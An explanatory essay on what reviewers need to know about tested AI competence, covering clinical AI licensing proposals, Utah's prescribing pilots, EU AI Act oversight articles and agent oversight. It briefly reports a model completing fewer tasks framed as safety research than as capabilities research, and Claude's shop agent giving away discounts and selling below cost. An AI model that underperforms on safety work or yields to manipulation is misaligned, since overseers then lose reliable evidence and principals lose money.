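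The study tested GPT-4, an old model by now, so it can't show where current models are uneven. In newer work, such as Khaitan and colleagues' experiment with unsolved mathematical problems, the AI predicts its own success on each task. The forecasts in that experiment were too high but still useful for ranking. The way a task is described can also change the result. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

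### What a test report should tell a reviewer

A reviewer can judge whether a result applies to the case in hand only if the test report contains a few basic facts. For the invented test of 200 appeals, they would fit on half a page:

| Fact | Example | How a referee could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Drafting tool 2.3, standard settings, with the May edition of the statute database | Compare it with the version now in use |
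| Date | Tested 4–8 May 2026 | Ask what has changed since, including the law |
| Cases | Appeals closed in 2025, none of them in the tool's database; half dismissals, half resignations | Compare the mix with their own caseload |
| Sample size | Right on 98 of 100 dismissals (plausible range 93% to 99%) and 82 of 100 resignations (73% to 88%) | Decide which drafts to check most carefully |
| Scoring | Two senior referees checked the outcome and the cited statute, but not the summary of testimony | Check the testimony, since nobody tested it |
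| Known gaps | No appeals with testimony in Spanish, and none with more than 100 pages of documents | Treat such appeals as untested |

The entry on known gaps is the easiest to use because it requires no arithmetic. A referee who receives a draft based on Spanish testimony knows that the 90% figure doesn't apply to it, and can go back to the recording before reading the draft.

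## Medical credentials as a model for licensing AI

A test report shows how well an AI did, but someone still has to decide what the AI may do and how closely a person should check it. Hospitals make the same decision about every new doctor. Their supervisors rely on credentials and seldom look at exam scores. Credentials list what a doctor may do, with or without supervision, based on evidence of competence. Several doctors and policy groups in the United States now want similar credentials for AI.

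### How a hospital decides what a doctor may do

Suppose a US hospital hires a surgeon who wants to remove gallbladders. The head of surgery has never seen this person operate. The surgeon's state licence is evidence that they have a medical degree, passed the national exams and did some supervised training. But the licence covers all of medicine, so a psychiatrist's licence also permits gallbladder surgery. Board certification is more specific, because it requires training and exams in one specialty.

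The hospital then decides for itself whether to grant privileges, which are permissions to perform named procedures there. For a period afterward, colleagues watch the surgeon's first operations or check the records. Hospitals call this focused review, and they repeat it when a doctor takes on a new procedure or gives cause for concern. They also conduct ongoing review of all doctors on staff, tracking figures such as complication rates. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, health systems can suspend privileges over safety concerns.

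The American College of Physicians holds that licensing should protect the public from care beyond a clinician's training, skills, experience and "demonstrated competence". A licence can't do this alone, because doctors keep learning new techniques after they receive it. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada therefore wants measures to assure competence in a new technique, including handling complications, even for clinicians who already have a licence and privileges.

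Privileges are the most useful of these credentials to a supervisor. A nurse who sees an unfamiliar operation on the schedule can look up whether the surgeon may perform it, without interpreting any statistics. Similarly, a referee could easily follow a rule that a drafting tool may handle dismissals but not resignations. The rule would not help the referee identify which dismissal drafts were wrong.

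### Two proposals to license AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. According to Bressman, Shachar and Stern's *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), it has cleared more than 1,000 tools, mostly for narrow tasks. They argue that device regulation doesn't suit generative models, which can do many kinds of clinical work, and that licensing would be more reliable. Responsibility is also harder to assign when one company builds a model, another adapts it and a third adds software.

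Penn LDI sets out the parallels that Bressman and colleagues draw:

| | Clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Degree, national exams and supervised training | Exams in predefined skills, then a supervised pilot at an accredited health system |
| Scope of practice | Approved services, patients and degree of autonomy | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy, with guidance on supervising each function |
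| Local privileges | The health system approves specific procedures and reviews outcomes | The health system's AI committee approves functions within the licence, monitors quality and can switch the model off |
| Continuing oversight | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated exams every year and reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Fines, retraining, suspension or loss of licence | Probation, required repairs, suspension or loss of licence, with a public database of disciplined models |

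Liability would depend on how independently the AI works. When it has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm. When it works more independently, as it might on low-risk tasks, liability would move to the developer, so a developer that wanted its product to work unsupervised would have to pay for more of the product's mistakes. But a supervising clinician would be liable for errors that only someone with the test results could anticipate. The guidance on supervising each function would be the natural place to describe those errors.

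Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a second proposal in JAMA in April 2026, for AI that carries out clinical tasks without supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how it would work at a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors:

1. The AI takes all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
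2. It enters a period of supervised work at the clinic, in which clinicians review its cases over a set volume of patients.
3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. The licence expires after a year or two unless the AI qualifies for renewal, and monitoring continues throughout.

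The exam requirement is stricter for AI than for people, since a doctor who scores below the median can still pass. Bergman argues that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of doctors limits how much an AI that assists them can do. The shortage also makes the second step difficult, because a clinic without doctors has nobody on site to review the AI's cases. Reviewers would have to work remotely or come from somewhere that probably needs them too.

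Both groups want national standards. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. States would still set rules on scope of practice and supervision. Bressman and colleagues prefer a federal licensing board, but would leave testing before release to the FDA and much of the discipline to state medical boards.

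### Licensing a company or authorizing a function

State legislatures may act before Congress does. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for them. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. Under version 2.1, released in September, a state would license a company as a new type of healthcare provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) compares this bill with a framework that the American Medical Association (AMA) published in October.

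| | Cicero Institute's model bill | AMA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what receives permission | A company, as a healthcare provider | An AI system, for a defined clinical function |
| Standard | Performance at least as good as that of a reasonably prudent human provider | Evidence beforehand and demonstrated performance afterwards |
| Greatest autonomy | Diagnosis, treatment and prescribing without a person supervising each case | Depends on the function |
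| Responsibility | The company, with a cap on some damages during the trial period | Shared according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm |

The last entry in the AMA column comes from a separate paper on liability that the association released two weeks after the framework.

The case for the bill starts from the shortage of care. In an earlier version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, the Cicero Institute counts long waits and a lack of specialists as harms that delay makes worse. It argues that patients will use medical AI whatever legislators do, so legislators can only choose between regulated services and unregulated apps. A licensed provider could bill insurers and would have to carry malpractice insurance. Because the institute expects existing professions to resist competition, any rule restricting what the AI may do would need a two-thirds vote of a board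 appointed by the governor.

The AMA is concerned that AI agents can complete several steps of a task before a clinician can intervene. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework covers which tasks an AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The framework uses the word "licensure", but a footnote explains that this doesn't mean a licence to practise medicine. In November the AMA headlined an article on its new policy "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". Some doctors have asked for more, and a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March called for model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care.

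Each side has a financial interest in the outcome. The AMA represents doctors, who could lose work to licensed AI. The bill would help AI companies by capping damages and requiring private insurers to recognise the new providers.

For someone reviewing an AI's output, authorization for a named function is more informative than a company licence because it at least concerns the task under review. A company can keep its licence while replacing the software behind its service, so the licence is weak evidence about the version in use unless the regulator ties it to that version.

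Under version 2.1, a company would also automatically receive a provisional licence, based on its own sworn statement, if regulators did not decide within 90 days. The Cicero Institute wants the deadline because officials could otherwise block an application by ignoring it. But a doctor could not tell from a provisional licence whether anyone outside the company had examined the service. Automatically refunding the fees or referring the application to an outside tester would also put pressure on officials, without creating a credential that might not be based on any test.

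The January version of the bill would also have exempted much of the AI that people review today. It defined "advisory AI" as software that makes suggestions for a clinician or patient to consider. Advisory AI for preventive care, chronic conditions and non-critical illness would have needed no licence. Doctors reviewing these suggestions would therefore have had no credential to consult, although doctors reviewing AI for critical conditions would have had one.

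### What 100 patients can show

Utah is already testing a form of authorization by function in a pilot with Nolla Health that began on October 5, 2026. The company's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the AI makes them for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

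The first stage protects patients directly, because the physician can stop a wrong prescription. In the second stage, a patient may have used the wrong treatment for days before anyone notices, so the review mainly provides evidence about future patients.

Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is:

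1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

For *n* = 100 this is 3.0%, or 4.7% with one error. After 500 patients without an error, it falls to 0.6%. The table shows how easily a fault could go unnoticed at each point, assuming the physician recognises every error.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 patients | Chance of no errors in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% |
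| 0.5% | 61% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% |

The first stage can therefore reveal a tool that is often wrong, and 500 patients are probably enough to reveal one that is wrong 1% of the time. Neither can rule out an error that affects one patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for mild acne, since most wrong creams do little lasting harm, but it would not be for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

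The highest plausible error rate is greater when the group of patients is smaller. If every decision was right for ten patients with a rash that resembles acne but needs different treatment, the error rate for such patients could still plausibly be as high as 26%. A physician who knows this could keep approving prescriptions for doubtful rashes after the 100th patient and relax supervision only for obvious acne.

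These calculations are too optimistic if the physician misses errors. In the endoscopy study described by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians corrected 42% of an AI's wrong answers. If Nolla's physician noticed the same share of errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 7% even after 100 cases with no recorded error. Nolla could reduce the risk of missed errors by having the physician write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

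After the 500th patient, the size of the weekly sample matters more than the length of the record. If the physician checks a random 10% of decisions, about ten wrong prescriptions will go out, on average, by the time one appears in the sample. With a 2% sample, about 50 will. These averages hold whether errors are common or rare, although rare errors take longer to accumulate. Checking more of the unusual cases would find errors sooner if the AI is more often wrong on them, but the physician would still need some random checks to find errors in cases that look routine.

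### Agreement with doctors in Utah's refill pilots

Utah's earlier pilots were for renewing prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The first involved Doctronic, a company whose AI can process renewals of nearly 200 common medications. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state made exceptions to its laws on licensing, scope of practice and telehealth prescribing, among others. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026).

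Under the original rule, the AI could send refills directly to pharmacists after filling 250 prescriptions under a physician's review, if it met its benchmarks and the state approved. With nearly 200 drugs, that is little more than one prescription per drug. The state later required each group of medications to reach 250 separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This prevents the AI from qualifying to renew heart drugs based on its record with allergy pills. After that stage, physicians check a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

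A second company, Legion Health, has a pilot for psychiatric medications such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to review the first 250 requests in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. The company can move to monthly samples only if the physicians agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first group and more than 99% of the second.

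To pass the first stage, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements. An AI with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time. The second stage allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 cases, so an AI with a 3% rate would almost never pass. The second stage is a much better test because it includes more cases, but by then the AI's refills are already reaching patients.

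Like overall accuracy, a high agreement rate is weak evidence of competence when nearly all requests should get the same answer. If physicians would refuse four of the first 250 requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 98.4% of the time and pass. To detect this problem, the state could report the AI's false omission rate and false discovery rate, counting each referral to a physician as a flag.

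Some early results for Doctronic address this concern. According to slides from the State of Utah, the system was generally overcautious, and clinicians agreed with it as often as with each other. If most disagreements were unnecessary referrals, they took extra time but put patients at little risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months nobody had notified the state of a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risks. An outside test found ways people might manipulate the system, though the state judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

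A physician's name appears on every refill, even when the AI sends it to the pharmacy without anyone reviewing it. In those cases, the physician has approved only the procedure the AI follows. A pharmacist who sees the name could easily assume that the physician looked at the patient's record. The pharmacist can refer any refill to a physician at the company, but would have more reason to do so if they knew that no person had checked it.

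### Criticism of Utah's approach

Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, compares Utah's AI refill pilot to early American medicine, when doctors' training varied enormously. In 1910 the Flexner Report exposed the poor quality of many medical schools, and shared standards followed. Bressman fears that Utah is repeating the earlier disorder, with companies setting their own benchmarks, persuading regulators to accept them, and promising to study the results after release. Bressman also argues that the refill software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device, whereas Utah and Doctronic treat prescribing as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

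Utah answers the complaint about benchmarks by letting companies only propose them. The state's AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them, with advice from clinicians, and the state publishes the final agreement. In October 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced partnerships in *Commerce News & Announcements* with outside evaluators, who will examine new proposals. The state's medical board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise the prescribing pilots, and the AI office says it has met with the board to address those concerns.

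Bressman's description of software prescribing independently was also somewhat premature. About three months into the pilot, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every Doctronic prescription. This early stage was closer to the supervised training Bressman recommends than Bressman suggests.

The argument for common standards is stronger. Utah's agreements specify what each company must achieve, but other states don't have to use the same numbers or count disagreements the same way. A doctor who reads that an AI "passed a state pilot" would need to know which state ran the pilot, which drugs it covered and which version was tested. Utah warns that an agreement is not an endorsement of the product, so the doctor shouldn't treat participation as a credential.

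### What an exam shows about a person and an AI

Bergman and Bressman both support licensing AI, but they disagree about exams. Bergman and colleagues would begin with the exams that doctors take. Bressman considers passing them no longer meaningful for AI, because a model can answer test questions very well and still invent facts, tell users what they want to hear or behave unpredictably in a clinic.

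An exam can cover only a small part of medicine. A high score is weaker evidence of competence in the rest for an AI than for a person, because an AI's abilities are more uneven and it hasn't spent years in classrooms and hospitals.

The same difference affects what a supervisor can conclude from watching a few cases. Suppose safe surgeons make a serious error in 2% of operations and dangerous ones in 20%. Ten operations without a serious error are then 7.6 times as likely with a safe surgeon. If training has left only one dangerous surgeon in 100, those ten operations reduce the chance that a new surgeon is dangerous from 1% to about 0.1%. If an AI's earlier tests leave it equally likely to have either error rate, ten cases without a serious error reduce the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to only 12%. A hospital that supervised an AI for as many cases as it supervises a new surgeon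 would therefore be taking a much larger risk with the AI.

Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that evaluators can test an AI on far more cases than they could test a person on. No surgeon can perform 3,000 test operations before starting work, but an AI can quickly process 3,000 old refill requests. If it made no errors, its plausible error rate would be at most 0.1%. Old requests can't reveal every problem, since a live patient might misunderstand a question or leave out a symptom. But testing on them first would let supervisors spend the supervised period on problems that appear only with real patients.

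A narrow scope also makes a general exam less important. To license an AI for mild acne, regulators can test it on acne and the conditions people mistake for acne, rather than infer its skill from questions about kidneys. This argument is much less convincing for Bergman's rural clinic, where patients may arrive with any condition. There the AI must at least recognise which cases are outside its scope, so evaluators would have to test its referrals as thoroughly as its diagnoses.

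### When the licensed AI changes

Periodic tests make sense for doctors because their abilities change slowly, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight. Bressman and colleagues propose updated exams every year, and Bergman and colleagues propose renewal every one or two years. If a developer released four versions a year, most of them might be replaced before the next exam.

Restarting supervision after every change would solve this problem but could make supervision permanent. An acne service that follows Nolla's three stages and sees 50 patients a week would reach its 500th patient after ten weeks. If the developer replaced the model every eight weeks and each replacement reset the count, the service would never reach the stage of weekly samples. The developer might then delay updates, including ones that fix errors.

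A cheaper approach would be to rerun the first 500 cases on each new version. If the new version decided 20 of them differently, a physician could review those 20 before patients used it. The physician would then approve prescriptions for a shorter trial period, in case the new version made mistakes with patients unlike those in the 500 cases.

Supervisors' skills can also change. Bressman told Penn LDI that using AI could cause clinicians to lose skills or never develop them. Someone who learned to diagnose acne mainly by checking the AI's answers may be a less demanding reviewer than a physician with 20 years of experience who judged the first 100 prescriptions. A rising rate of agreement with the AI could then reflect the reviewers' decline as much as the AI's improvement.

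### Faults that every copy shares

When a doctor misunderstands a drug interaction, the mistake affects that doctor's patients and a colleague may notice it, but the same fault in an AI is present at every clinic using that version.

Suppose 1,000 clinics each treat ten patients a year who take two drugs that are dangerous together. If each clinic has its own doctor and 1% of the doctors don't know about the interaction, about 100 patients a year receive the wrong treatment. Now suppose all the clinics use one AI, which has a 1% chance of the same fault. The expected number of wrong treatments is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that no patients receive the wrong treatment and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do. Asking another copy of the AI for a second opinion would not help, because it would have the same fault.

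Shared faults also have an advantage, because what one clinic discovers applies to the others. A developer can repair every copy at once, which no medical board can do with doctors. Clinics can also combine their evidence. If ten clinics each review 100 cases without finding an error, their 1,000 combined cases reduce the highest plausible error rate from 3% to 0.3%. Combining evidence works only if the clinics use the same version and treat similar patients. Bergman cites the Epic sepsis model as a reason for every health system to measure results on its own patients.

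Licensing could make this exchange of evidence routine. Bressman and colleagues propose a public database of models that regulators have disciplined and the plans to correct them. A physician could then learn that an AI had missed a drug interaction in another state, and check for it the same day. The database would be more useful if it also included errors that had not yet led to discipline.

Suspension is harder when many clinics depend on one model. Colleagues can usually take over a suspended doctor's work, but if a regulator suspends an AI that provides most of the primary care in several rural counties, patients there may have nobody to see. The regulator may therefore hesitate even when the evidence is strong. A clinic can respond less drastically by restricting the AI's local privileges. It could stop the AI from prescribing the two drugs together, require a clinician's approval for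 patients who already take one of them, and let the AI continue its other work while the developer repairs the fault.

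## What laws and certificates require reviewers to be told

The licences proposed for medical AI would show a supervisor which tasks an AI may do. Other rules require somebody to disclose test results, but usually to an organisation, a regulator or a judge, so the person who checks a particular output may never see them.

### Accuracy figures under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These are either AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, or AI for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm Arthur Cox includes employment, access to essential services and the administration of justice among those purposes. A tool like Nevada's would probably belong to the second group if a European benefits office used it.

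The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the provider must supply instructions for use. These have to include:

- the accuracy that the provider measured and that the deployer can expect, with the metrics used
- foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy
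- "when appropriate", the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the test data
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help people interpret the output

The European Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage in the Act, urges providers to communicate performance figures clearly and without misleading statements.

A provider that took these duties seriously would supply most of what a referee needs. But Article 13 lets providers choose which metrics to report. The maker of the blood-clot tool described earlier could truthfully report its high sensitivity and specificity, and leave each hospital to work out that most flags there would be false. The maker can't know every hospital's base rate, but it could easily give the false discovery rate for three or four different base rates.

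The Act also mentions performance for groups of people but not for kinds of case. In the invented Nevada test, the tool's weakness on resignation appeals would have to appear under the broader heading of "limitations of performance", where a provider could describe it vaguely.

Sometimes the provider lacks information too. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hypothetical recruitment system built on another company's language model. The system reads CVs, scores applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final choice from it. The researchers warn that secrecy about the underlying model can leave the provider without enough evidence and the employer unable to oversee the system properly.

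The provider can still test the finished system on old applications, but secrecy makes it harder to find out whether those applications were in the model's training data, or why the system fails. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't catch the most worrying error, which is ranking a good applicant too low because the model misread their CV.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, addresses part of this problem. A company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. Even when the duty applies, it covers only disclosure between the companies, and the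 information must still pass through two more steps to reach the reviewer.

### What overseers must be able to do

The person who reviews the output comes in with the European Commission's *Article 14*. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected performance
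2. remain aware that they may rely on it too much
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or override its output
5. stop it safely

Article 14 lists abilities the overseer needs but doesn't name any fact that anyone must tell them. A referee can hardly "properly understand" a drafting tool's limitations without knowing that it is much weaker on resignations than on dismissals. But a provider might argue that a notice saying "this tool can make mistakes on complex appeals" is enough, and its wording doesn't settle whether the article requires more.

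The second ability in Article 14 is also one-sided, because it covers over-reliance but not under-reliance, which was the clinicians' main fault in four of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. A general warning about over-reliance would probably make such clinicians less accurate, so it would be safer to warn them about the kinds of case in which the AI fails.

The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check protects the public less if both people find the same faces confusing. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 16% of them. If their errors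 are correlated at 0.41, the figure Shi and colleagues found for people and AI models, both will confirm about 26%.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, which may be how test results reach the reviewer. If the instructions require the screen to show a draft's accuracy by type of appeal, the deployer has to arrange it. If they don't, no article expressly requires the deployer to pass on the figures.

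The Act is more explicit about what people other than reviewers must be told. An employer must inform workers before subjecting them to a high-risk system, and a deployer that uses a system listed in Annex III to help make decisions about people must inform them. A deployer would therefore have to tell a claimant that AI was involved in their case, but the referee who signs the ruling has no equally explicit right to see the AI's test results.

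Organisations may also comply only on paper. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can observe whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person could overturn an output in practice. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has an interest in the problem, but the concern is reasonable.

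The difficulty is smaller than Bauer suggests, because an office can test its reviewers. It could mix ten drafts with known errors into a referee's ordinary work and withdraw them before they took effect. A referee who normally corrects 45% of wrong drafts would miss all ten in only about one test in 400, so a score of zero would be strong evidence of ceremonial review. The test would also need to include correct drafts, since a referee who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires such a test.

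### Application dates, guidelines and standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed the first date from 2 August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

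Under the amending regulation, a provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can generally keep selling that type and model afterward without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A reviewer in 2028 could therefore be using a high-risk system that has no Article 13 instructions.

The duty that already applies to reviewers' knowledge has become weaker. The Act's original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The legislators wanted to spare small companies a burden, which makes sense for a small shop that uses a chatbot. But the individual's level of knowledge matters when that person signs benefit rulings, and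 the Act doesn't guarantee it until Article 26 applies.

Standards should eventually turn the broad wording into specific requirements. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. The Commission describes the standards as voluntary but decisive for legal certainty. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

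In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. A draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry can skip the final vote, and comments from the enquiry will go into the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The first edition of the oversight standard might therefore be published without error rates, even if someone pointed out during the enquiry that the draft omitted them.

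That draft is called prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN, published it in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A copy costs at least €105.20. According to DIN, it is mainly for organisations that put AI on the market or into service, so reviewers would benefit only indirectly. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness in how such standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

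Official guidance is also incomplete. The Commission consulted until 23 June 2026 on draft guidelines about which systems are high-risk. Bauer reports that, under the draft, adding a person to the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't actually overturn its output. Spain's AI supervisor has issued practical advice on human oversight, but describes it as provisional until the European standards arrive (AESIA, 2025).

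### Oversight of AI agents

An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, so a reviewer may have no single output to accept or reject. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act suits such systems poorly. Its main example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found out which drinks people wanted and ordered them, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

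Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) a poor fit for agents, although robustness comes closest. The simplest reason is that small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without error only 61% of the time, if its errors are independent and it doesn't repair them. A provider could put either figure in the instructions. The paper also criticises the oversight rules, because people use agents so that they don't have to supervise each action.

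*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial reply. It points out that the Act deliberately covers AI systems of any design, and that its definition already includes systems with varying autonomy that may adapt after deployment. The Act's duties therefore apply to agents in principle, if the use is high-risk. But the paper concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. That may be sensible, because a test record is of little use to a reviewer if the agent has since changed and nobody knows how.

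The other reply is that oversight can happen before and after the agent acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose agent answers email, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests. The leader sets rules in advance, including when the agent must ask for help, and later inspects its records and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues consider this arguably compatible with Article 14.

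It would require different test results. Suppose the agent handles 300 messages a day, of which ten need the research leader's attention. It refers eight of those ten, along with 12 that it could have handled alone. The research leader can easily spot the 12 needless referrals, but the two missed messages are among the other 280. Someone who inspects 14 of those 280 at random each day will find a missed message about once every ten days. The research leader therefore needs earlier test results that show how often the agent fails to ask for help and with what kinds of message, which an overall accuracy figure such as 99% would not show.

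### Meaningful human involvement in data-protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone with the capacity to correct the system. A mandatory signature can put a person in the chain without giving them that capacity.

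The 2018 guidelines from European data-protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The GDPR also requires organisations to give affected people meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, but it doesn't require them to give the reviewer any test results.

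A human may also sign off too late to keep a decision from counting as automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The rate at which a lender's staff override the score is weak evidence of judgment, though the lender might cite it to show that it doesn't draw strongly on the score.

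California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The regulations took effect in January 2026. Businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those tools. If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't apply to the tool, and the business doesn't have to give the required notices and opt-outs. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to claim that their reviewers qualify.

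The first condition comes close to requiring knowledge of tested competence. A recruiter who sees "poor match" can't interpret it without some idea of how often the label is wrong. But the regulations don't list error rates, or any other test result, among the things a reviewer must know. They also don't consider whether the reviewer's analysis ever affects the decision, so a review done only as a formality could meet all three conditions.

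### Predictive tools in US health records

US health-record rules are more specific about test results. A 2024 regulation, HTI-1, applies to developers of federally certified record software. When they supply a predictive tool with the software, such as a sepsis model, they must let users open a plain-language description of the tool's 31 "source attributes". These include its purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, its validity and fairness in tests, and how the developer monitors and updates it.

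In principle, this gives a doctor direct access to facts that, under the AI Act, go to the hospital. But the doctor has to open the description to see them, and nothing requires the relevant fact to appear next to an alert. The regulation also sets no minimum accuracy. A developer must describe tests on data like its own, but can mark results from outside data as unavailable. A result from the developer's own data could badly mislead a doctor in Michigan, where 87% of alerts from Epic's updated sepsis model were false.

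In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the source-attribute requirement as part of a wider programme of deregulation. The requirement stands until a final rule removes it. The argument for removal is strongest if few clinicians ever open the descriptions, but that would also be a reason to move one or two of the 31 facts onto the alert itself.

### Approving machine learning in aviation

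In aviation, a regulator examines the evidence before anyone uses the system. The AI Act leaves the detailed rules to aviation law, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for comment. Neither document is a binding certification standard.

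The guidance starts from the conditions in which the system will operate. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, these might include certain kinds of runway, weather and light. The applicant must show that its data cover those conditions, keep the test data separate from the training data, and measure how well the system performs and how stable it is when the inputs vary. The required performance depends on the possible consequences of a failure.

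Testing can't provide all the evidence. For large aircraft, a failure that would cause a catastrophe must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this through trouble-free operation would take three billion hours. Applicants therefore also have to show how they developed the system and what protects the aircraft when the system fails.

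EASA's scheme is the most useful of these to someone reviewing a single output. Under its guidance, systems should check whether their inputs are within the tested conditions and indicate how reliable the output is, and training should cover how to respond. A pilot approaching in unusual fog could learn that the runway system was operating outside its tested conditions. A benefits office could copy this cheaply by using software that recognises Spanish testimony and marks the draft "untested" before the referee reads it.

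### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

In a US trial, the reviewers are a judge and often a jury. Expert witnesses in federal courts have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, but a party might try to present an AI's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. The judge could admit such output only if it met the same conditions as expert testimony:

- it will help the judge or jury
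- it rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it reflects a reliable application of them to the case

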